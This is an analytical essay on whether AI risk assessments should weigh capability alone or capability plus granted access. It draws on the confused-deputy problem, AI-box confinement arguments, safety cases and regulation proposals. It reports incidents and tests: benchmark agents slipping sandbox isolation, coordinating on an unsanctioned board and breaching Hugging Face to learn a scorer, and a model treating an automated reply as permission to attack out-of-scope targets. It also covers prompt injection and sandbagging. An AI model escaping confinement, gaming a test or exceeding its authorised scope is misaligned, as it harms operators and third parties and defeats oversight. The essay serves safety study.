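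### The confused deputy

An agent can also extend its reach through another program that has more access. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics on its own use. The same folder held the billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

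The compiler was a deputy that acted partly for the user and partly for the system's owner. It used the owner's permission to carry out the user's request, so the user did not have to break in. The cp command that Miller and Shapiro describe has the same weakness.

Suppose the company in the running example takes the payment credentials away from a research agent it no longer trusts. If the research agent can still send invoices to the accounts agent, and the accounts agent pays them, the research agent has lost its permission to pay but kept much of its authority over the money. To use that authority, it only needs to be able to write a plausible invoice.

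Many companies run agents in ways that make such confusion hard to detect. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. At 43% of organisations, agents used a shared or generic account, and 31% let them use a human user's identity. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* adds that 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The sample is small, and Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, commissioned the survey.

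Running an agent with the permissions of whoever makes the request solves part of the problem. If an intern who may not make payments asks the accounts agent to pay an invoice, the bank's software refuses. But if the finance director asks the agent to summarise his emails, the agent has all of his permissions, including permission to make payments, and one of the emails may contain instructions to pay somebody. Giving the agent permission only to read the emails would be safer, but somebody would have to foresee what access each request needs.

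## Access that a system obtains for itself

A capable system can also obtain access that nobody granted it. Suppose the company takes the payment credentials away from the accounts agent but still lets it search old email, where a bookkeeper once sent the bank password to a colleague. A weak agent may never find the message or realize how it could use it, while a stronger agent may find it, log in and make payments again. The company has granted both agents the same access, so it can't tell from its list of grants what either can do.

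The two agents differ in reachable capability because a system's abilities affect which affordances it can reach. We can extend the earlier notation by writing A → A′ if some behaviour in B(A) would give the system the affordances A′. A system may need several such steps, for example from the email archive to a password and from there to a bank account. Its abilities determine both what it can do with each set of affordances and which sets it can obtain, so if training enlarges B, its reachable capability can grow even if the affordances it is granted stay the same.

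The worked example with the 20-hour path shows how a restriction loses value. There, a credential cut a harmful path from 20 hours of skilled work to 4, so withholding it adds 16 hours. Under Ord's original formula, b extra hours of work multiply the chance of success by

2^(−b/H)

where H is the system's time horizon. At a horizon of 2 hours, withholding the credential leaves the system with 1/256 of the chance it would otherwise have. At 50 hours it leaves 80%. The later curve with k = 0.6 gives 18% and 78%, so the two curves disagree widely about the weak system but agree that the restriction barely hinders the strong one.

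To keep the same protective effect, b has to double whenever H does. If horizons double every four months, a barrier that takes an expert 16 hours to get past today would have to take 128 hours a year from now. This calculation treats the barrier as ordinary work and assumes that nobody notices an attempt. Some barriers don't fit the formula. For example, a system on a machine with no network connection can't reach the internet however long it works on the machine's software, though it might persuade someone to plug in a cable.

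### The argument against confinement

Long before any AI agent ran in a sandbox, theorists debated whether people could confine a very capable AI. Much of the debate concerned Oracle AI, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. LessWrong's entry on the subject credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies* contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and with systems that act on goals of their own. An oracle looks safer than either because its contextual capability is limited to answering questions.

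In *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, challenged the view that an AI could not talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer who held this view played the guard. The guards in his first two games let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the guards.

The case against confinement can be put together from this debate as five premises:

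1. People keep a channel to the system open, because a system that nobody can consult is useless.
2. The system is able enough to find a flaw in the barrier, or an argument that moves its guards, that the barrier's designers missed.
3. The guards are fallible, and over a long enough period one of them gives in or makes a mistake.
4. The system has some aim that more access would serve, and it acts on that aim.
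5. A single escape is enough, because people could not recapture the system.

If all five claims are true, confinement eventually fails. Only the claim about finding flaws and arguments is purely about ability. The claims about the open channel and the fallible guards concern people, and the claim about acting on an aim concerns propensity. Whether an escape is final depends on the system's ability relative to that of everyone trying to stop it.

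Defenders of confinement can try to weaken several of these premises. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers physical barriers, the system's use of social engineering, and which questions are safe to ask. A system that may answer only yes or no has much less opportunity to persuade anyone than one that can hold a conversation, and wiping its memory after each question would stop it from manipulating the same guard for weeks. These restrictions also make the system less useful. And because people act on the answers, even a very narrow channel affects the outside world.

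Another of their proposals, utility indifference, tries to change the system's aims so that it does not care about certain outcomes. If it worked, the system would have no reason to look for a way out, however able it was. But it depends on getting the system's motivation right, and confinement was supposed to protect people if that motivation was wrong.

Yudkowsky's games are only weak evidence that guards are fallible. Two people gave in, but the game could not release anything dangerous, and a real guard might take more care. On the other hand, the player in the box was human, and a more persuasive system might succeed where he would have failed. *Thinking Inside the Box* concludes in its abstract that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

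The debate about boxed AI gave less weight to the possibility that owners would give a system outside access without being persuaded. A system that can act is more valuable to them than one that can only answer, and companies now routinely give agents browsers, credentials and payment cards. The systems that got past restrictions in 2026 were agents of this kind, which had extensive access from the start.

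### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access and were not permitted to communicate with one another. They could install software from an internal server that could fetch packages from the internet. This gave the sandbox a channel to the outside, which, as in the confinement argument, the agents needed for their work.

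METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

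| Restriction or safeguard | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged messages through the shared server | Mostly a weak restriction |
| No internet access | Agents got out through the same server | Both ability and a weak restriction |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Agents entered its systems | Both ability and a weak restriction |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI was not running it on these tests | A missing safeguard |

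Communicating required little ability from the agents. METR notes that the minimal permissions for installing software were enough, because the server did not keep its users' activity separate. Reaching the internet was harder. OpenAI says that the agents combined several flaws that neither it nor the server's makers had known about, which a much weaker model could hardly have done. At Hugging Face, publicly exposed credentials helped the agents, but they also had to find new flaws.

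OpenAI staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, a team there saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and had the server rebuilt, but didn't understand the extent of the agents' communication. By 8 July, agents had regained their message board and internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

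OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Some monitoring would still probably have been better than none.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) had first reported that they wanted the benchmark's answers. They could already produce the required answers, but their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

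Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The premise that a system acts on some aim that more access would serve therefore doesn't require a wish for freedom or survival, since the aim here was to pass a test.

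The number of agents mattered as much as the ability of any one agent. METR says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined the board, and OpenAI found that some saw the board and declined to take part. But a barrier has to withstand the most capable and persistent agents. If 20,000 independent agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the barrier, at least one succeeds 86% of the time, and it can then pass on what it found. An internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits, so another model's discovery gave them access.

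OpenAI also reran tests of this kind with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, and found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The attack depended on the models' inclination to exploit the server's flaws as well as their ability to do so. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

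METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of that work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover what happened to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### The September restriction and the Medicare portal

OpenAI tightened its isolation after the attack, but on 20 September 2026 another agent got past an internet restriction during a training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. The restriction was a filter on an existing internet connection, so the agent only had to get around the filter. A weak restriction was therefore at least part of the cause. It is unclear whether an average model would have managed to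 get around it.

The Medicare case is harder to judge. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) says that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, which implies that the portal had some restriction and that it failed. The confirmed facts don't establish whether the agent found a difficult flaw or the portal protected those files badly, or whether OpenAI had meant the agent to be on the internet at all. The incident is good evidence that agents reach things their operators never meant them to reach, but it provides little evidence about how much ability that takes.

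### Stronger models behind the same barriers

Testers can put different models behind the same barrier to separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of weak restrictions. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

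| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An administrator's password would have given any of these models control of the network at once. Without one, Sol made no progress, while GPT-6.2 Astra took control using 15 hours of work and $168 of computation. The ability needed to take over this network from the models' starting position therefore lies between Sol's and Astra's, at least under AISI's conditions.

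Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models in effect began from a position of assumed compromise, though still without credentials. Part of their success therefore came from a weak barrier. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network. The difference between the two success rates would show how much starting inside helps a given model.

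Zero Energy measured whether models could break in when told to. An earlier test, which AISI published on 28 September 2026, examined whether models would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. It ran entirely in simulation, with the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts harmful code into software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

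It is tempting to conclude that more capable models go out of bounds more often. But a completed attack takes both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

rate of completed attacks = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Astra's rate in AISI's simulation was 4.6 times Sol's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on a set of long cyber scenarios, a factor of 2.2. If skill made the same difference in AISI's simulation, Astra must also have attempted attacks about twice as often. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only rough, but it shows that the headline figures cannot separate greater skill from greater willingness to attack.

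Other evidence on willingness points the opposite way. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives models a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This result and the earlier evidence may both be right, because a model trained out of the kind of overstepping developers have already seen can still overstep elsewhere. In a clarification added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

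Some of Astra's attacks may also have come from a misunderstanding about permission. The model often asked before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A plain refusal might have stopped some of Astra's attacks. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed local systems in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

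The models could already reach the simulated targets, so they didn't have to break out of their environment to cross the stated limit. AISI also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. The test is decent evidence that Astra is better than its predecessors at completing an attack when it has the opportunity. It doesn't measure how often the public version, with its safeguards on, would do the same.

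### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues extend the idea of self-obtained access to a whole society. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which advanced AI systems have acquired enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them on their own. A loss of control would then require only a catalyst. Because the definition includes access that systems could obtain, a society might enter this state because its models improved, even if it granted them nothing new.

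Stix and colleagues expect capabilities to keep rising, and economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into more important roles with more access. Unless people handle this carefully, they argue, society will probably end up in the state of vulnerability. In that state, a loss of control could be started by misalignment or by a "pure malfunction", a failure unrelated to misaligned aims. Solving alignment would remove only the first catalyst, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a malfunction will never happen. After tracing several theoretical pathways, they conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

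Even if most pathways out of the state end badly, their number says little about probability, because one benign pathway may be much likelier than all the others combined. A better test is to ask how often a catalyst occurs that people fail to contain. If the chance is h in any year, the chance of avoiding one for T years is

(1 − h)^T

If h stays at 1%, society has a 37% chance of getting through a century without an uncontained catalyst. For any constant h above zero, that chance falls towards zero as the years pass, which is why the argument depends so heavily on "eventually". But if h starts at 1% and people reduce it by a tenth every year, the chance of never having an uncontained catalyst is about 90%. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to think that h will not be zero, but their conclusion depends on the stronger claim that h will not keep shrinking, which doesn't follow from the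 impossibility of ruling out malfunctions.

The conclusion is also more plausible for small losses of control than for large ones. Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations, which cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which includes human extinction. The Hugging Face attack looks most like a deviation, although OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to the attack. A random malfunction could easily cause something similar. To cause extinction, a malfunction would have to persist despite everyone's efforts to stop it, which is much more likely if the system has aims that lead it to resist.

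Stix and colleagues don't think the state of vulnerability makes disaster certain. They recommend holding it in "perennial suspension" with testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect and emergency plans. These measures would have to keep h in the formula low year after year. Fixed barriers won't do that if the 2^(−b/H) rule is even roughly right, because each doubling of the time horizon weakens them. If models improve and the barriers don't, h will rise, and the century in the example will be less safe than it would be at a constant 1%.

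## Should assessments be tied to capability alone?

If barriers weaken as models improve, an assessor might disregard them and judge a model only by what it can do. In a joint assessment, the assessor would also consider the access and permissions that people have granted. Judging by capability alone may lead a developer to hold back a model that would do no harm in a chat window. But a developer that relies on current access may clear a model that its customers connect to their bank accounts a month later.

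### The case for capability alone

Someone assessing a model before release usually does not know where it will be deployed. Other people will later decide what it can access, and the assessor can neither monitor nor bind them. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during development. The assessor therefore judges the model itself, because only the model will be the same in every deployment.

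Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that if the context is invisible, nobody can properly ask the safety question, let alone answer it by studying the model. Their example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The linked page is malicious, but the model never sees it, so a model that refused to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. They say their argument is mainly about misuse by people and applies less strongly to accidents. It also needs some adjustment for misaligned systems, since an agent that holds a payment credential may know its context very well, in which case only the assessor lacks the information.

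Developers also have some knowledge of how their models will be deployed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists features of a deployment that they can adjust, including how many agents run at once, how many actions an agent may take in a row, which high-stakes uses are prohibited, and how closely the provider monitors outputs. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. The argument from ignorance is therefore strong for a model that anyone can download but weak for an agent that its developer runs.

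Access also tends to grow, because of the economic and strategic pressures that Stix and colleagues describe. An assessment of the original deployment then goes out of date even if the model has not changed. This is a reason to reassess models when their access grows, but not to assess every model as if it already had broad access. Reassessment depends on companies noticing the growth, however, and the surveys described earlier suggest that many would not.

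A third reason to ignore today's restrictions is that they can stop applying if a developer publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that experts believe determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. Sharkey and colleagues add that the most capable models are the most likely targets of theft and the most likely to be able to copy themselves out. High capability and uncontrolled access may therefore tend to occur together.

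The argument for assessing capability alone is close to decisive for published weights, because nobody can recall the copies and an assessor has to allow for whatever tools a stranger might attach. It is weaker for closed weights, because the chance of theft depends heavily on the developer's security. If two companies hold identical models and only one guards the weights well, an assessor who looks only at capability has to rate the two equally. That rating is justified only if theft is treated as certain, which is usually too pessimistic. Otherwise the assessor has to consider security, which is a matter of access rather than capability.

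Highly capable systems may also obtain access that nobody gave them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Whether a particular model can do this depends on the barrier as well as the model. The hardened network that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol did not stop GPT-6 Astra, and a weaker network might have stopped neither. An assessor therefore has to examine the barrier before deciding to leave it out of the assessment.

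The best argument for capability-based assessment is that a developer can test a model before releasing it, and hold it back if the results are bad. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, but a better one than training compute and much easier to evaluate than risk itself. They describe how developers have based policies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs additional safety measures.

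Capability tests show only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw when first tested on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer that had cleared the model based on the 5% result would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do.

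Ruling out harm from a misaligned system is harder than ruling out misuse. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human has drawn out, or deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers can count on a warning from weaker "precursor" abilities, because the dangerous ability might appear soon after the precursor or at the same time.

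### The case for counting access

Outside AI, engineers normally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, the assessment accounts for the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper contrasts this with "upstream" work on frontier models, which considers questions such as whether a model could evade human control, whatever its application.

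An upstream test can miss risks that arise only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each might pass a test by itself, but the pair may pose a serious risk if the agent can consult the weaker model. The assessor would have to know about that connection to see the risk.

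A popular model has far too many deployments to assess them all. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think it virtually impossible to examine every risk scenario for a general-purpose system in open-ended use, and suggest that developers may have to argue for the safety of specific applications instead. Requiring assessments for individual uses can also create absurd paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs and services. As they read it, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

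An assessor does not have to examine each customer separately, because many deployments give a model the same kinds of access, and adding an affordance never shrinks the set of things a system can do. Ten kinds of access that a customer can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations. If a system cannot cause a certain harm with all ten, it cannot cause it with fewer, so a single assessment rules out that harm for every combination. If it can, the assessor removes the most worrying kinds of access and repeats the assessment. This shortcut works for harms that are beyond a system's ability. It works less well for accidents, which can become rarer with more access, for example when an agent can look up a supplier's records before paying.

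Joint assessment is also useful when nobody knows which capabilities are dangerous. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each capability, or at what level each becomes critical. For instance, researchers disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself to survive and adapt on its own. Several capabilities might also be dangerous in combination even when each is below its own threshold, and thresholds for single capabilities do not usually account for this.

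Stix and colleagues start with extrinsic factors, such as access, because policymakers can restrict them without settling open questions about a model's capabilities and propensities. Nobody has agreed on how much access is too much, but a company that removes a credential knows that it has made theft harder, even if it can't say by how much. They present their approach as a complement to work on capabilities, and concede that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal if anyone knew how to build one.

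Developers use their models before releasing them, so a test just before release may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a developer could lose control of a powerful misaligned model just by training it and using it internally. Internal use need not involve research. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that has a model trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other systems and staff.

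A defender of capability-based assessment can answer that developers should test earlier, and Sharkey and colleagues do want tests throughout training. Even then, developers need to consider a model's access to know when an early test is urgent. An unfinished model's abilities matter little during offline training but become important as soon as a researcher connects it to the internet.

Finally, people can change access quickly. The company in the running example can cancel the accounts agent's bank credential in a minute, whereas retraining a model takes far longer and may not remove the unwanted skill. A joint assessment can therefore lead directly to a remedy. But an employee can restore the credential just as quickly, which would make the assessment wrong.

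Critics of joint assessment object that restrictions may fail, and the previous section gave several examples. The sensible response is to credit a restriction only to the extent that it would hinder the system being assessed. In the earlier calculation, withholding a credential almost always stopped a weak system but barely hindered a strong one. An assessor who ignored the restriction would be nearly right about the strong system but would greatly overestimate the risk from the weak one. Judging how much a restriction helps requires an estimate of the system's capability, so a joint assessment still needs capability tests.

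Restrictions also make systems less useful, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. An accounts agent that cannot make payments, for example, loses much of its value. But some restrictions reduce usefulness less than others. If the agent also holds a credential for the company's live customer database, which it never needs, removing that credential leaves it just as useful. Capability-based assessment can also limit usefulness. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is. The developers' thresholds may then be too strict, because other factors, including lack of access, would have prevented the harm.

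### Every capability test assumes some access

The two methods are less distinct than they have seemed so far. Measuring a system's absolute capability would require testing it with every hypothetical affordance, which nobody can do. A tester has to choose some tools, a time limit and a budget. If T is the set of affordances in the test, the tester can observe at most part of B(T), in the notation used earlier. The tester then reports the result as the model's capability.

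A capability-based assessment is a joint assessment of capability and access in which the tester fixes the access in advance and applies the same choice to every deployment. Much of the dispute is about whether to assume the access that the system has today, the access it will probably have in a year, or the access a thief could give it.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state such choices openly. It lists three assumptions behind any test that clears an existing model: the testers have thought of every relevant path to harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and the testers have adequately drawn out the model's abilities. The second assumption fails if the harmful task can be done without the tested skill, and an AI system may find ways to do it that would not occur to a person.

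For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access to the model than users will have. Testers might take a version without safety training and fine-tune it (train it further) for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers still fail, ordinary users probably will too. This margin disappears if the weights leak, because attackers can then also fine-tune the model. For harm that a misaligned system might cause by itself, Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify assuming that testers have found its full abilities.

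Testers can also add a margin for the future. Buhl and colleagues sketch an assessment that allows for one year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompts, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computation. Once developments exceed these allowances, the developer has to make its case again. But computation is an unreliable measure of this margin. Sharkey and colleagues cite a training method that greatly improved a language model's performance on many tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

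If testers gave a model every possible affordance, including help from human experts, almost any model would look dangerous, and the test wouldn't show which affordance made the difference. Testers would learn more by running the same model under several conditions, perhaps first with no tools, then with a browser, and then with both a browser and a working credential in a file it can read. If the model succeeds in 5% of runs with only the browser and 60% with the credential as well, the company knows to worry more about the credential.

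Agreeing to report T would not end the dispute, because an assessor would still have to decide whether to assume that a model lacks some kind of access when nobody can verify it. Supporters of capability-based assessment would assume that the model has the access. That is reasonable for published weights, but the company can check what access the accounts agent has.

### Two systems in three situations

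Suppose the company's accounts agent runs on a fairly weak model, with a time horizon of 2 hours, and holds credentials for the payment system and the live production database. The company also has a much stronger model, with a time horizon of 50 hours, that answers employees' questions in a text window and has no tools. To keep propensity out of the comparison, assume that both models are misaligned and would steal a large sum if they could.

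With the payment credentials, the theft would take a skilled person 4 hours. With ordinary tools and an internet connection but no credentials, it would take 20 hours. The company might stop requiring approval for the weaker agent's payments, which would shorten that agent's path to 2 hours. It might also give the stronger model the credentials and checks that the weaker agent has now. Or someone might steal either model's weights and run it with tools and internet access but without the company's credentials, and the path would again take 20 hours.

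The percentages below use Ord's original formula and give each system's chance of success if it tries once.

| Situation | Weaker agent | Stronger model | Greater risk, by capability alone | Greater risk, by joint assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 25% | About 0%, unless a person acts for it | Stronger model | Weaker agent |
| After the foreseeable expansion | 50% | 95% | Stronger model | Stronger model |
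| After theft of the weights | 0.1% | 76% | Stronger model | Stronger model |

Assessing capability alone ranks the stronger model as more dangerous throughout. Assessing capability and affordances together ranks the weaker agent as more dangerous today, when it can reach the money and the stronger model cannot. With the later curve (k = 0.6), the figures become 35% today, 50% and 86% after the expansion, and 6% and 67% after a theft, but the ranking stays the same.

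The two methods disagree more often about accidents. The weaker agent can already delete the production database by mistake, and after the expansion it would probably still be more likely to do so than the stronger model with the same credentials. Deleting a database takes very little ability, so a test for dangerous capabilities would not detect this risk. Stealing the weights does not increase the risk, because the thief's copy cannot reach the database.

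The company may want one ranking for the whole year. If the chance that both expansions happen is q, and they would happen at once, the weaker agent's chance of stealing the money is 25% + 25% × q and the stronger model's is 95% × q. The stronger model is the greater risk when q is above about 36%, and this threshold is somewhat lower if theft of its weights is also possible. The ranking therefore depends on the credentials the weaker agent already holds and on the access that may be added later, as well as on capability.

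### Proposals between the two

One compromise is to assess each system under the strongest access it can reasonably be expected to get. In the example, the company would use the row for the foreseeable expansion and treat the stronger model as dangerous before connecting it to anything. This works when one company controls a system and knows its own plans. For a model on general sale, nearly every kind of access is foreseeable because some customer will try it, so the compromise becomes hard to distinguish from capability-based assessment. It is also unclear whether theft counts as foreseeable. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of increasingly general models.

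Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever access is about to expand, for example before a developer distributes a system more widely or attaches new tools. The audit would include tests, a risk assessment and planning for different scenarios. Releases would happen in stages, starting with trusted evaluators, and each stage would need its own audit. Sharkey and colleagues also want developers to commit beforehand to what they will do if a test reveals danger, and see little purpose in testing without that commitment.

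This puts the effort where risk changes, but a company that adjusts its agents' tools every week could not audit every adjustment. Buhl and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which changes an assessment covers and which require a new one. Such a list can miss gradual growth in access. Suppose ten small grants each shorten what remains of a 20-hour path by a tenth, and none is large enough to require an audit. The path shrinks to about 7 hours, and the chance of success for a system with a 10-hour horizon rises from 25% to 62%. The company should therefore compare each new grant with the access at the last audit, rather than with the previous day's. Even so, access that a system obtains for itself would not prompt an audit, because nobody proposed it.

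Koessler and colleagues propose starting from risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Using risk as a common unit would also let a developer treat different dangers consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds for, say, persuasion and autonomy might allow quite different amounts of risk.

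Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues do not want developers to rely on them directly. They recommend choosing an acceptable level of risk, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and then using those capability thresholds for most decisions. Suppose that the company accepts a 1% chance per year that its agent steals a large sum, and believes that the agent has a 2% chance of trying once. The agent's chance of success can then be at most 50%. Under the formula used above, that limit is a time horizon equal to the length of the path:

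- With the payment credentials, the threshold is a horizon of 4 hours.
- Without them, it is a horizon of 20 hours.

At a given risk tolerance, the capability threshold depends on what access the AI has, so a threshold is valid only for the access its risk model assumed.

The thresholds depend on the estimated chance of an attempt. If that chance is really 20%, the agent's chance of success must stay below 5%, and the thresholds fall to about 55 minutes and 4.6 hours. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an attempt well enough to know which thresholds are right. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, although it also stops them from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

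Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier regulation to the developer as an organisation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They object to triggers based on a model's training computation because a small model can outperform larger ones. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a vetoed California bill but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also object to triggers based on a model's dangerous properties because these would reward developers for not looking for such properties.

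In proposing entity-based regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after leaving the factory. A regulator that oversees the whole organisation can consider internal use, the security of the weights and connections between models, all of which affect access. But the proposal mostly settles whom to regulate, and the regulator still has to choose between capability-based and joint assessment for a particular system. The company that granted the credentials in the running example would not be covered, because it spends nothing on developing AI. Other rules could apply to it, since Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose entity-based regulation as the only kind.

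### Inability and restriction in safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence that its system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts: the objective, the arguments, the evidence and the scope. An objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. The scope includes who has access to the system and how.

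An inability argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In the earlier notation, this means the harm is outside B(A) for every set of affordances A within the scope. An argument from restricted access is that the system could cause the harm with some affordances, but does not have them and will not get them. Buhl and colleagues would class this as a control argument, since it relies on measures that prevent the harm.

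Arguing that a system is unable to cause harm takes different evidence from arguing that its deployment restricts it from doing so. For inability, the developer has to show test results and reasons to believe that better scaffolding or more computation would not change them. For restriction, it has to show what the system can reach, how strong the barriers are, and who can change them. A new scaffold that raises a score from 5% to 71% invalidates an inability argument even if nobody has granted the system any access, while a new credential invalidates a restriction argument even if the model is unchanged.

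If someone steals the weights, the deployment restrictions are gone at once. An inability argument then still holds only if the testers allowed for everything a thief could add to the model. If they relied on having better access than any attacker, the argument always depended on the weights being secure.

For the weaker agent in the table, the company could make a fair inability argument about theft of its weights, since a stolen copy would have only a 0.1% chance per attempt on the 20-hour path, though that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. The company cannot argue that the agent is unable to misuse the payment credentials or delete the database, so it has to restrict the agent's access, for example by capping payments and removing the database credential. For the stronger model, the company has no inability argument. Its case depends on the text window, what employees do with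 the answers, and how well the developer guards the weights, so it would need a new case if it gave the model an email account.

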